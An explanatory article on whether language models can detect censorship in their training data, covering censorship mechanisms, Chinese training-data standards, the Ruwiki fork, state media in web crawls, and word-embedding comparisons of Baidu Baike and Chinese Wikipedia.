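# Can a language model recognize that its own training data was censored?

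## What counts as censored training data, and what counts as noticing it

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. Most of what a model can tell a user about history or politics comes from its training text, and other people have often interfered with that text first. Governments delete articles and block websites, newspapers print what officials send them, and the companies that build the models discard documents before training. The question is whether a model can detect any of this using only what it has learned.

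The text a model learns from is its training corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages by which developers turn a corpus into a chatbot. They first collect and clean the text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts text from the corpus, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it. Over weeks or months the weights come to reflect grammar and many facts, because predicting text well requires both. In post-training, which uses far less computation, developers shape the model's tone, its helpfulness, and what it declines to discuss. The finished model has no copy of the corpus to search, so it cannot list its training documents and count the missing ones. It can only judge whether there are gaps by using what it can still produce.

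A word embedding is learned from the same kind of text as a language model, but is simpler. It is a list of numbers that represents a word, based on the words that appear near it. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, give the example of "purse", whose numbers are close to those of "handbag" and far from those of "airplane". An embedding can't answer questions, but it makes a slant in the text easy to see. If a corpus mentions elections mostly alongside words for disorder, the numbers for "election" end up closer to the numbers for those words.

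### Five ways a corpus becomes slanted

Some text is missing because nobody dared to write it. Chinese law forbids speech that harms the national interest or spreads rumours, which could cover nearly anything, so careful writers avoid more than the law clearly forbids. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) calls this control by fear and says that in practice the state aims it at people with an audience, such as journalists, academics, activists and entertainers. Others quote and copy these people, so their silence probably removes more text from a corpus than their numbers suggest.

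Deletion censors text that somebody has already written. A social media company takes down posts at the government's direction, or a keyword filter stops them from appearing. A deleted post can still reach a training corpus if a crawler, the software that copies web pages in bulk, happened to copy it before it was taken down.

Blocking keeps readers from reaching a text but leaves the text unchanged. Roberts classes both blocking and deletion as friction, which makes information harder to get but still available to a reader with enough time, money and interest. Blocking damages a corpus more gradually, because a source that stays online and uncensored can still lose contributions. Yang and Roberts explain that when China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia, the site lost its mainland readers, and then writers elsewhere, who were not blocked, contributed less because fewer people would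 read their work.

In flooding, officials publish so much approved text that it crowds out the rest, without removing anything. Roberts describes government workers who post cheerful comments under false names, and newspapers that are instructed to run coordinated articles around major political meetings. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, use the term state-coordinated media for news that a government scripts or selects, whatever outlet prints it, and they treat flooding and removal as two powers of the same state. The share of state-controlled text can also grow without any new effort by a government. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, attribute part of the growing share of controlled outlets in English state-media web pages to independent publishers closing their sites to crawlers while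 the controlled outlets mostly leave theirs open. China is the best-studied case but, as their title suggests, not the only one.

Developers do the last round of filtering themselves. Much of this is housekeeping, such as removing duplicates, and some is for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) aimed to produce a model that durably lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons. It searched every training document for terms on a blocklist, sent documents with two or more of those terms to a machine-learning classifier, and removed the ones the classifier flagged.

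A state can also order the filtering. China's national standard for generative AI services, translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets requirements for training data as well as for models. An earlier draft, which appears in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, barred developers from collecting data from any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" information. Under a rule like that, a newspaper with more than 5% forbidden political content would be excluded entirely, including its weather reports. In another CSET translation, also titled *Cybersecurity Technology*, of a companion draft on training data, the translators note that the drafters' idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

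A corpus is censored if text is missing from it because an authority disapproved of the content. This definition applies whether or not the authority was right, and it covers filters that remove weapons information as well as political filters. Strictly speaking, it excludes a corpus that has only been flooded with approving text. Flooding still matters here, because a reader who finds one critical page among a thousand approving ones is not much better off than a reader who finds none.

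### Refusals are a different thing

All five processes change what the model learns from. Refusals come later, in post-training, when a developer can teach a model to refuse questions about a protest that its corpus described in full. The model may then retain the fact but withhold it, as Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found with several Chinese models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes the same distinction in safety work, between teaching a finished model to refuse dangerous questions and shaping the data so that it never learns the answers.

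Refusal training and censored pretraining data can look identical to a user, since the model gives no answer in either case. A different prompt may bring out a fact that the model withholds, but not one that pretraining never supplied, unless the model can infer it from other things it learned. A government can impose refusals only on developers it controls, but Waight and colleagues stress that it can also influence models it does not regulate through the data they are trained on. A count of refusals is therefore weak evidence of how censored a corpus is, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) warns that refusal rates are an incomplete measure even of political control over the model itself.

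### Four levels of recognition

People are not very good at noticing censorship. Roberts told the commission that most users do not see that someone else's post has gone missing, and that those who run into a block often blame a computer fault. She later told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding reroute people without making it obvious that a censor is involved. A model, like a person, could fail to notice several different things.

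In an invented case, a large crowd carries lanterns through Oresk, a provincial city in the country of Marovia, in April 1994. Police break up the march, and the government bans all mention of it. Years later a developer trains a model mostly on Marovian text, and a user asks what happened at the Lantern March in Oresk. Here are four answers the model might give.

1. It recites the public fact that models like it learn from censored text. "I learned largely from Marovian sources, which are subject to censorship, so my account of political events may be incomplete."
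2. It notices that its knowledge of the topic is thin. "I know very little about a march in Oresk in 1994. I can't give you its size, its cause or its outcome with any confidence."
3. It judges that the thinness comes from deliberate removal and not from obscurity. "I know little about this march, and that is strange. I can tell you about Oresk's floods, football results and council quarrels in March and May of that year, but I have almost nothing for April. A minor event would not take the football with it. I think somebody removed the coverage."
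4. It adjusts its beliefs accordingly. "The one account I have mentions a small disturbance and no injuries. It comes from the government, and other accounts seem to have disappeared, so its silence about injuries tells you little. I think it more likely than I otherwise would that the march was large and that the police used force. I don't know how many people were hurt."

Words like "notice" and "judge" are shorthand for what an answer depends on. They imply nothing about experience.

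The fourth answer is hard to get right because the model has to adjust its beliefs by the right amount. A ban makes it more likely that something embarrassing happened, but it does not reveal what, and a model that went straight from "the government hid this" to "hundreds died" would have replaced one unsupported belief with another. Flooding creates a different problem. If Marovia had published ten thousand articles about a riot by drunken hooligans, the model's knowledge of the march would not seem sparse. The accounts would lack variety, repeating the same phrases and the same three witnesses, and the model would have to notice that instead.

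### The counterfactual test

A fluent model can produce any of these four answers for bad reasons, so the wording alone doesn't show whether it recognized the censorship. An answer shows recognition only if it would have been different had the corpus not been censored.

"Not censored" covers two situations, and a good answer has to respond to both. In one, the corpus contains everything people wrote about the march before the ban. In the other, nobody removed anything, but the march was so small that hardly anyone wrote about it.

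| Level | Coverage removed | Coverage restored | Event merely obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recites the public fact | General warning about censorship | Same warning | Same warning |
| 2. Notices thin knowledge | "I know little" | A detailed account | "I know little" |
| 3. Judges the cause | "Somebody removed this" | A detailed account | "Probably a minor event" |
| 4. Adjusts beliefs | Discounts the official version | Weighs the accounts against each other | Takes the short record roughly at face value |

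Level 1 fails because the model would attach the same warning to a question about the march, or about Oresk's football results, whatever its corpus contained. Level 2 passes in part because the model responds to a real gap, but it cannot tell whether coverage of the march was censored or the march was too dull to attract any. The model's answer depends on the censorship itself only at level 3.

The model gives the warning at level 1 because journalists reported the censorship, not because of the gap in its training data. Had Marovia never censored anything, there would have been no such reports for the model to learn from. The comparison therefore has to hold the public reporting fixed and restore only the missing coverage. With that coverage restored, the model would still give the same warning.

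A model's refusal to answer questions about Oresk doesn't show that its training data was censored, even if its refusals closely match the censor's list. If post-training taught the model to refuse these questions, it would refuse them even after training on the full corpus.

Researchers studying introspection in language models use a similar requirement. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls it grounding: a model's description of its own state must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. In his example of an ungrounded report, a model correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to. Level 1 statements are likewise true but learned by rote. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same criterion.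 In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) also require a causal link between state and report, because a self-report may otherwise just echo the many self-reports in the training text.

The echo problem also applies to level 2. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model outputs a statement of uncertainty, it may be repeating the way people hedge in similar contexts. If Marovian writers habitually hedge about protests, the model may hedge about a protest even if it has learned a lot about it.

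Lindsey also excludes cases in which a model works out its state by reading its own output, but recognizing censorship does not require this condition. Suppose the model writes down everything it knows about Oresk month by month and notices a gap in April. The censor caused that gap, so a model that correctly infers censorship from it has recognized the censorship, even though this would not be introspection in Lindsey's sense.

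The test has a precursor in the theory of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* records Robert Nozick's 1981 proposal that a person knows something by a given method only if the person would not believe it by that method were it false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity, and most now reject it as a requirement for knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the main reason. Someone with ordinary eyesight knows that he has hands. Yet by Nozick's condition he cannot know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were, he would still believe that he was not. It seems absurd to say that he knows he has hands but does not know that he is not such a victim.

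That objection is much weaker against a test of recognition. If a censor removed every trace of the march from the training data, the model would answer just as if the march had never taken place. It might still know that its corpus was censored, from a newspaper report for instance. Whether that counts as knowledge is debatable, but the model would not have noticed the censorship.

The full test requires training the same model twice, once on the censored corpus and once on the restored one. Waight and colleagues call repeated training from scratch on different mixes of data prohibitively expensive for large models, and outsiders do not know what the commercial corpora contain. *Deep Ignorance* comes close by comparing filtered models with an unfiltered one, though its purpose was to test whether the filtered knowledge stayed out. A cheaper substitute is to keep one model and vary the question: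 ask about the Lantern March, then about a similar march in a country with a free press, then about a village procession that no newspaper bothered to cover. A model that suspects censorship in all three cases has learned to repeat a phrase, not to recognize censorship. These control questions are weaker evidence than a second model would be, because no two events differ only in whether they were censored.

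## How state control shapes encyclopedias and web text

Encyclopedias are attractive as training text because they are large and free to copy and cover almost every subject. The Chinese government has shaped the two best-known encyclopedias in Chinese by controlling what editors can publish on Baidu Baike and by blocking mainland readers from the Chinese-language Wikipedia.

### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

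Baidu Baike is an online encyclopedia run by Baidu, the company behind China's dominant search engine. Users write its entries, much as they do on Wikipedia, but under stricter rules. Wikipedia publishes changes at once and lets editors stay anonymous. Baidu Baike, as Yang and Roberts described it in 2021, reviews every change before publishing it and makes editors register their real names. In entries on national leaders, politics and the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*. The site also blocks some entries entirely. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages for the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests that ended when the army fired on crowds in Beijing, and for Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders, the site automatically returned an error.

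These rules affect a training corpus in different ways. When a title is banned, the corpus lacks a page that should be there. Under the rule on sources, a page can still be long, detailed and well referenced, so a model that learned from it would have no shortage of information on the topic to notice. When an editor drops an idea because her account carries her real name, the corpus contains no trace of it.

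China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off from its founding in 2001, has blocked all of it since 19 May 2015, and later extended the block to every other language. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about three million page views a day, and the loss of readers also left it with fewer writers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about sixteen times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Blocking explains only part of this gap. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?*, a 2013 comparison of Chinese encyclopedias, suggests that Baidu's dominance in internet search may have helped its encyclopedia more than the blocks did.

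Yang and Roberts think the difference in size may be why researchers who build Chinese language software increasingly use Baidu Baike. If so, the government helped steer training data toward an encyclopedia it controls without changing the text of Chinese-language Wikipedia. The choice affects what models learn, because word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias treat terms such as "democracy" quite differently.

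### Why a missing entry proves little

One way to find censored entries is to look up the same titles in different encyclopedias. Jason Q. Ng did this for Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies internet controls. His script looked for 5,143 titles and search terms, some politically sensitive and some merely popular, on Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Hudong, a rival Chinese encyclopedia. It found matches for 3,600 on Baidu Baike and 3,539 on Hudong. Each site lacked about three in ten, although each had more than seven times as many articles as Chinese Wikipedia.

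As one would expect, neither site had an entry for Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democracy in China, or for the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. But the script also found no entry for gas giant planets or for a list of dog breeds. Some of the harmless titles it reported missing did have entries. It missed the film *500 Days of Summer* because it had apparently searched for the Taiwan or Hong Kong title, while both mainland sites listed the film under another name.

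Ng also found that Chinese Wikipedia's article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei had more than 20,000 characters, while Baidu Baike's had about 2,000, even though Baidu's articles in the sample were longer on average. The gap looks suspicious, but Citizen Lab acknowledges that people outside the mainland may have been more interested in him. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora write most of Chinese Wikipedia, so it is a poor measure of what people in the mainland would have written without censorship.

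A missing encyclopedia article looks the same whatever the cause. The government may have banned the topic, the company that runs the encyclopedia may have dropped it to be safe, or users may never have written about it because they were afraid or not interested.

Ng could find the gaps, which is the second of the four levels of recognition set out earlier, but had trouble with the third, establishing their cause. He could also compare both encyclopedias, whereas a model trained only on Baidu Baike has nothing to compare it with. His most direct evidence was the message "You are not allowed to edit sensitive entries," which Hudong displayed when a user tried to edit certain locked pages. Crawlers don't try to edit pages, so a message like that would probably never reach a training corpus.

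### A Wikipedia rewritten to fit Russian law

The Russian encyclopedia Ruwiki is easier to study because it began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. If Ruwiki's editors changed a page they had copied, lack of interest can't explain the difference.

Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the Russian chapter of Wikipedia's parent organization, launched Ruwiki in June 2023. His editors copied the Russian-language Wikipedia and altered it to comply with Russian law. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) quotes Medeyko as saying that the process starts with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and moves on to consulting lawyers. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, cites reports that link Ruwiki's funding to Yury Kovalchuk, a media owner close to Vladimir Putin.

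*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) measured how Ruwiki changed articles copied from Russian Wikipedia. The researchers searched Ruwiki for the titles of 1,925,452 Russian Wikipedia articles, using data from May to September 2023. Both sites kept a numbered history of each page's versions. If Ruwiki's latest version also appeared in Wikipedia's history, the page was an untouched copy. Otherwise, the researchers went back to the last version the two sites shared and listed what Ruwiki's editors had since added, deleted or reworded.

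Over 97% of the pages were untouched copies, and just under 1% were unavailable. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75%, and in nearly half of those they had altered only things like formatting, references and images. But the changed pages accounted for about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and the editors had changed 77.5% of the articles that concerned both Russia and Ukraine.

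To sort the edits by subject, Trokhymovych and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, briefly summarize each one. They grouped similar summaries, then had the model reassign those that did not fit their group. About 44% of the classified edits concerned the war. The largest group, 24%, described occupied places as part of Russia instead of Ukraine, such as by changing "Donetsk Oblast" to "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% replaced words such as "invasion" and "war", and 8% altered statements about sanctions. Much of the rest was maintenance of tags and templates. These shares are less reliable than the page counts because a language model did most of the sorting. In *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026) compared word frequencies in more than 13,000 of the articles and likewise found that direct words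 for war were characteristic of the original Wikipedia.

The 2025 study leaves out pages that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. Later work may be harder. The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia* describes earlier versions of the site as open about how much editors had changed and when. It also gives examples of subtler rewriting, such as Ruwiki's account of the 1940 Katyn massacre, in which the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish officers. The account now casts doubt on the documents that prove who did it.

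A model trained on Ruwiki alone would detect few gaps. It would learn a good deal about Katyn, much of it slanted. A model also trained on Wikipedia would have two conflicting accounts and could detect the conflict. But routine removal of duplicates upsets the balance between them, because it would tend to drop Ruwiki's faithful copies from the combined corpus and keep its altered pages. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Medeyko has already announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki's text.

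### State media in web crawls

Encyclopedias are a small part of a modern training corpus. Most of the text comes from crawls of the open web. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published WorldStateMedia, a dataset that lets researchers measure how much of that text governments supply. They started from State Media Monitor, a database whose editors rate news outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. They then searched for the outlets' web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two cleaned collections of web pages that developers use for pretraining, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

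In English, state media of every kind supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in a crawl. The share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, which could have distorted the trend, but ratings from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

The shares are much higher in languages with little text online. The right-hand column of this table combines two of the figures that Li and colleagues report.

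| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A high share of state media does not by itself mean propaganda. The Norwegian and Māori pages come from public broadcasters with independent editors. The 10.4% figure for Uyghur is harder to interpret because State Media Monitor's controlled class includes both Chinese outlets and, since 2025, the US agency that runs Radio Free Asia, a persistent critic of Beijing. The figure therefore can't be taken as the Chinese government's share of Uyghur web text.

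State media make up only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages and 1.0% of Russian-language pages, because so much other text exists in those languages. These figures probably understate government influence, because the dataset identifies state media by web address and so misses state-coordinated articles in commercial newspapers. Waight and colleagues looked for such articles in CulturaX, another web collection.

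Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media while answering. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt before replying, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 720 questions that made them choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. Each dispute was presented in several languages, such as Russian, Ukrainian and English for Crimea. In some runs the models read state media from only one claimant, and in others from all claimants.

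State media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations of model and retrieval method and raised it in 2. Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues call this agreement factuality, which overstates what the test measures, because the ownership of these territories is disputed and a model that has just read Wikipedia has an advantage on a test that uses Wikipedia as its answer key.

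Li and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the languages of the other claimants. When the only articles retrieved for a question were English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in, the relative gap exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B. Retrieving articles from all the claimants made every model more consistent across languages. Li and colleagues treat the one-country condition as an approximation of a language whose text comes mainly from one state. The approximation is loose because a model can weigh a document in its prompt in ways that it may not be able to weigh text it was trained on.

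### What Chinese rules require of training data

Developers choose which pages from a crawl to keep, and China regulates that choice. Its main regulation is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023), which has applied since 15 August 2023 to services open to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids output that incites subversion or damages the country's image. It also requires them to guard against discrimination when they select training data.

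Two national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, turn such principles into procedures. One covers generative AI services as a whole, and CSET's translation of the final text appeared in 2026. The other is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Together they set out a sequence of checks:

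1. Before collecting from a source, the developer samples it and applies the 5% limit on "illegal and unhealthy" content, which the final standards keep from the earlier draft. A source can be a web domain or an entire open dataset.
2. After collecting, the developer samples again and drops any source that exceeds the same 5%.
3. The developer filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or human checks, and records the results.
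4. An assessor samples what is left. At least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean, and at least 98% of a larger sample that software checks.

The phrase "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks. They include copyright infringement and sex discrimination, which many countries also regulate, as well as subverting state power and "harming the national image". The standard on services calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks it lists under socialist core values. It also calls for developers to update the library at least weekly. A name can therefore be banned quickly, and the next filtering run would catch older articles containing it, even if nobody objected to them when they were published.

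Both standards also say that developers who use foreign data must combine it with a reasonable amount of domestic data. CSET's translators note that "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where many of Chinese Wikipedia's writers live. The rule ensures that text written under mainland censorship accompanies any foreign text, without removing the foreign text. A draft of China's rules for human-like AI companions went further by requiring datasets aligned with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The final rules took effect in July 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*.

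The standards don't reliably describe what Chinese models were trained on. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies are competing to release models quickly. Even a corpus that passes may contain some forbidden text, since the standards allow 4% of the hand-checked sample to be unclean, and 4% of a pretraining corpus is a very large amount of text. This fits the finding by Casademunt and colleagues that several Chinese models encode facts they refuse to state.

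The data standard requires developers to record the address of every website they collect from, attach it to each piece of text, and log what their filters did. Its drafters may not have intended this, but a company that complies could say a great deal about what is missing from its corpus. The model could not necessarily do the same, because nothing in the standard gives it access to those records.

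### When filtering is not censorship

Developers elsewhere also remove political text. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe a model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. They argue that Russian state-controlled media pollute the web with propaganda and that language models then repeat it. So they excluded websites on official and other blacklists, including sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They judged that the remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used software to sort it into 200 topics based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

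The resulting corpus is censored by the definition used here, whether or not Tilde was right to filter it. There is a strong case for excluding a known propaganda outlet, because its articles may be false and a model can't easily discount them. The topic filter is harder to defend, because a Russian exile writing about the bombing of Kharkiv uses many of the same words as the Defence Ministry, and the filter will tend to remove both. The damage is limited because Tilde applied this filter only to Russian text, so the model could still learn about the war from text in Ukrainian, Polish or English.

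A filter can also remove viewpoints that nobody wanted to suppress. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used collection of English web text, and found that a blocklist of offensive words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Such a list is meant to keep out pornography and abuse, but because it matches words regardless of context, it can block a memoir by someone who was called a slur or an article about gay rights. It would be odd to call this censorship of minorities, but a model trained on the filtered text still learns less about them.

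Motive separates censorship from clumsy filtering, but a model can't infer motive from a gap in its training data. Ng's discussion of locked encyclopedia pages suggests that outsiders can more easily check whether restrictions are transparent and who has the authority to impose them. Wikipedia also locks pages, but it publishes the list and lets users argue about it, whereas Citizen Lab found no such list for Baidu Baike or Hudong. Tilde decides only for itself, so another developer can download the same web collections and keep every page. China's rules apply to every company that offers a language model to the mainland public, so a user there who suspects a gap in one model will probably find a similar gap in another.

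Transparency helps people more than it helps the model. A later model trained on the paper may be able to describe Tilde's filter when asked, but that is recognition only at the first level. TildeOpen itself could not have learned about the filter this way, because Bergmanis and colleagues wrote the paper after training the model.

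## Word embeddings from a censored and an open encyclopedia

In the founding experiment on censored training data, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings learned from the censored Baidu Baike with embeddings learned from Chinese Wikipedia. They checked whether words such as "democracy" lay closer to words of praise or to words of blame in each set. They then used both sets in programs that classify news headlines as good or bad news, to see whether differences between the sets had any practical effect.

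They used embeddings that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had released with *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations*, a paper on how to test Chinese embeddings. Li's team represented each word as 300 numbers and trained them with Word2Vec, an algorithm that reads through a corpus and adjusts each word's numbers until they are good at predicting the words nearby. The team used the same settings for both encyclopedias and, before training, converted the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong into the simplified ones used in mainland China. Differences between the two sets of embeddings therefore come mostly from differences between the encyclopedias.

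### Scoring a word

A word's 300 numbers work like coordinates that set the direction of an arrow from a central point, the origin. Words that appear in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Yang and Roberts adapted a score that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had introduced in 2017 to find gender and racial stereotypes in embeddings. It takes a target word *t*, a set *A* of positive words and a set *B* of negative words:

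$$s(t, A, B) = \underset{p \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(t, p) - \underset{q \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(t, q)$$

The score is the target's average similarity to the positive words minus its average similarity to the negative words. Here is an invented example with two positive and two negative words.

| Similarity of "democracy" to | Open corpus | Censored corpus |
|---|---|---|
| "stability" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
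| "prosperity" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "chaos" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "decline" | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.45 − 0.15 = **+0.30** | 0.25 − 0.35 = **−0.10** |

In the open corpus, "democracy" is closer to the positive words, while in the censored one it is slightly closer to the negative words. The score measures which words a word tends to appear with, which is only a rough guide to what writers think of it. For example, an article crediting democracy with ending years of chaos would also bring "democracy" and "chaos" closer together.

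Two embeddings need to be adjusted before angles are compared between them, because an angle depends on where the origin is. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles from the origin, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 10 to each coordinate moves them to (11, 10) and (10, 11) and raises the similarity to about 0.995, although the distance between them is unchanged. Word2Vec can similarly place one embedding's words further from the origin than another's. To correct for this, Yang and Roberts standardized each embedding by subtracting the average value in each of the 300 dimensions and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Both sets of words were then centred on the origin and had the same spread.

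A single word's score could be due to chance, so they scored groups of related words. Suppose that "election" scores +0.20 in the open corpus and 0.00 in the censored one, and that "ballot" scores +0.10 and −0.20. With "democracy" included, the averages are +0.20 and −0.10, a gap of −0.30. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all six scores, about 0.19, gives an effect size of −1.6. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative effect size means that the words had more negative associations in the censored corpus than in Wikipedia.

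A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap by shuffling the scores between the two corpora and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only one of them gives a gap as negative as −0.30, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that effect size and p-value can disagree in this family of tests.

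The test also treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Near-synonyms appear in nearly identical contexts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated words. This probably makes some of the p-values smaller than they should be.

### What the two encyclopedias taught

Yang and Roberts tested ten categories. Some were ideas the Chinese government discourages, such as freedom, democracy, elections and collective action. The others were targets of propaganda, such as the Communist Party, surveillance, and people whom the Party praises or denounces. For most categories, three native speakers agreed on one representative word. The researchers collected the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia's embedding and kept those that were synonyms or narrower terms. This limited their freedom to choose words that would give the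 result they expected.

They also used two lists of positive and negative words. One came from research on Chinese propaganda, which presents the Party's rule as stable and prosperous and Western democracy as chaotic and declining. The other was a general dictionary of Chinese words that express approval or disapproval. As a benchmark, they compared the Wikipedia embeddings with embeddings learned from about seventy years of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

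| Category | Baidu Baike, propaganda words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words | *People's Daily*, general words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | −0.29* | −0.51 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.40* | −0.97 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.10* |
| Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 | +1.22 |

These effect sizes are relative to Wikipedia. Asterisks mark *People's Daily* results with a p-value above 0.05, which researchers usually treat as too weak to rule out chance.

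Although ordinary users write Baidu Baike, it differs from Wikipedia on the propaganda words in the same direction as the Party's own newspaper does, and for freedom and democracy it differs by more. The newspaper's own results are uneven, though. Whether it appears hostile to collective action depends entirely on which word list is used, and its results for surveillance and historical events fell just short of significance on the propaganda words (p-values of 0.06 and 0.08). Its results for the Party and the people it praises were large on both lists, so the evidence that official text flatters the Party is firmer than the evidence that it disparages democracy.

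These numbers, such as the effect size of −0.62, measure differences between two corpora, so someone with only the Baidu Baike embedding would have no baseline for comparison. Yang and Roberts ask what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like. The best standard they offer is a corpus from which nobody has excluded ideas in advance, and they note that it is hard to work out afterwards what somebody left out.

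### Slanted errors in a headline classifier

A slanted embedding does not necessarily cause harm. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) altered hundreds of embeddings to make them more or less stereotyped, then used them in programs such as hate speech detectors. In most conditions, the embedding's association score was either unrelated to how biased the program's errors were or negatively correlated with it. So it matters that Yang and Roberts also tested their embeddings in use.

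The researchers imagined a company that wants software to label news as positive or negative, which firms do to recommend articles or try to predict share prices. They drew 5,000 headlines at random from a standard Chinese news collection and labelled them by hand. For the test, they gathered headlines from Google News in July and August 2020, up to 100 for each of 182 political target words. They labelled these by the same rules, and 12,628 remained after they removed duplicates.

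The researchers represented each headline by the average of its words' embeddings. They trained three kinds of classifier on these averages: naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities; a support vector machine, which computes the best boundary between the classes; and TextCNN, a small neural network. They trained each kind separately with each set of embeddings. The training headlines and labels stayed the same, so any systematic difference between two classifiers of the same kind had to come from the embeddings.

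In the main analysis, which left out neutral headlines, the TextCNN classifiers that used the two encyclopedias were almost equally accurate, at 82.84% and 81.60%, but they tended to err in different directions. Yang and Roberts compared each classifier's label with the human label for the same headline and averaged the differences by topic. The table gives results from the version that includes neutral headlines. A negative number means the classifier using Baidu Baike rated the topic more negatively than the one using Wikipedia, and asterisks again mark p-values above 0.05.

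| Topic of headline | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.03* |
| Democracy | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.02* |
| Collective action | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.00* |
| Surveillance | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.01* |
| Communist Party | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| People the Party praises | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.08 |

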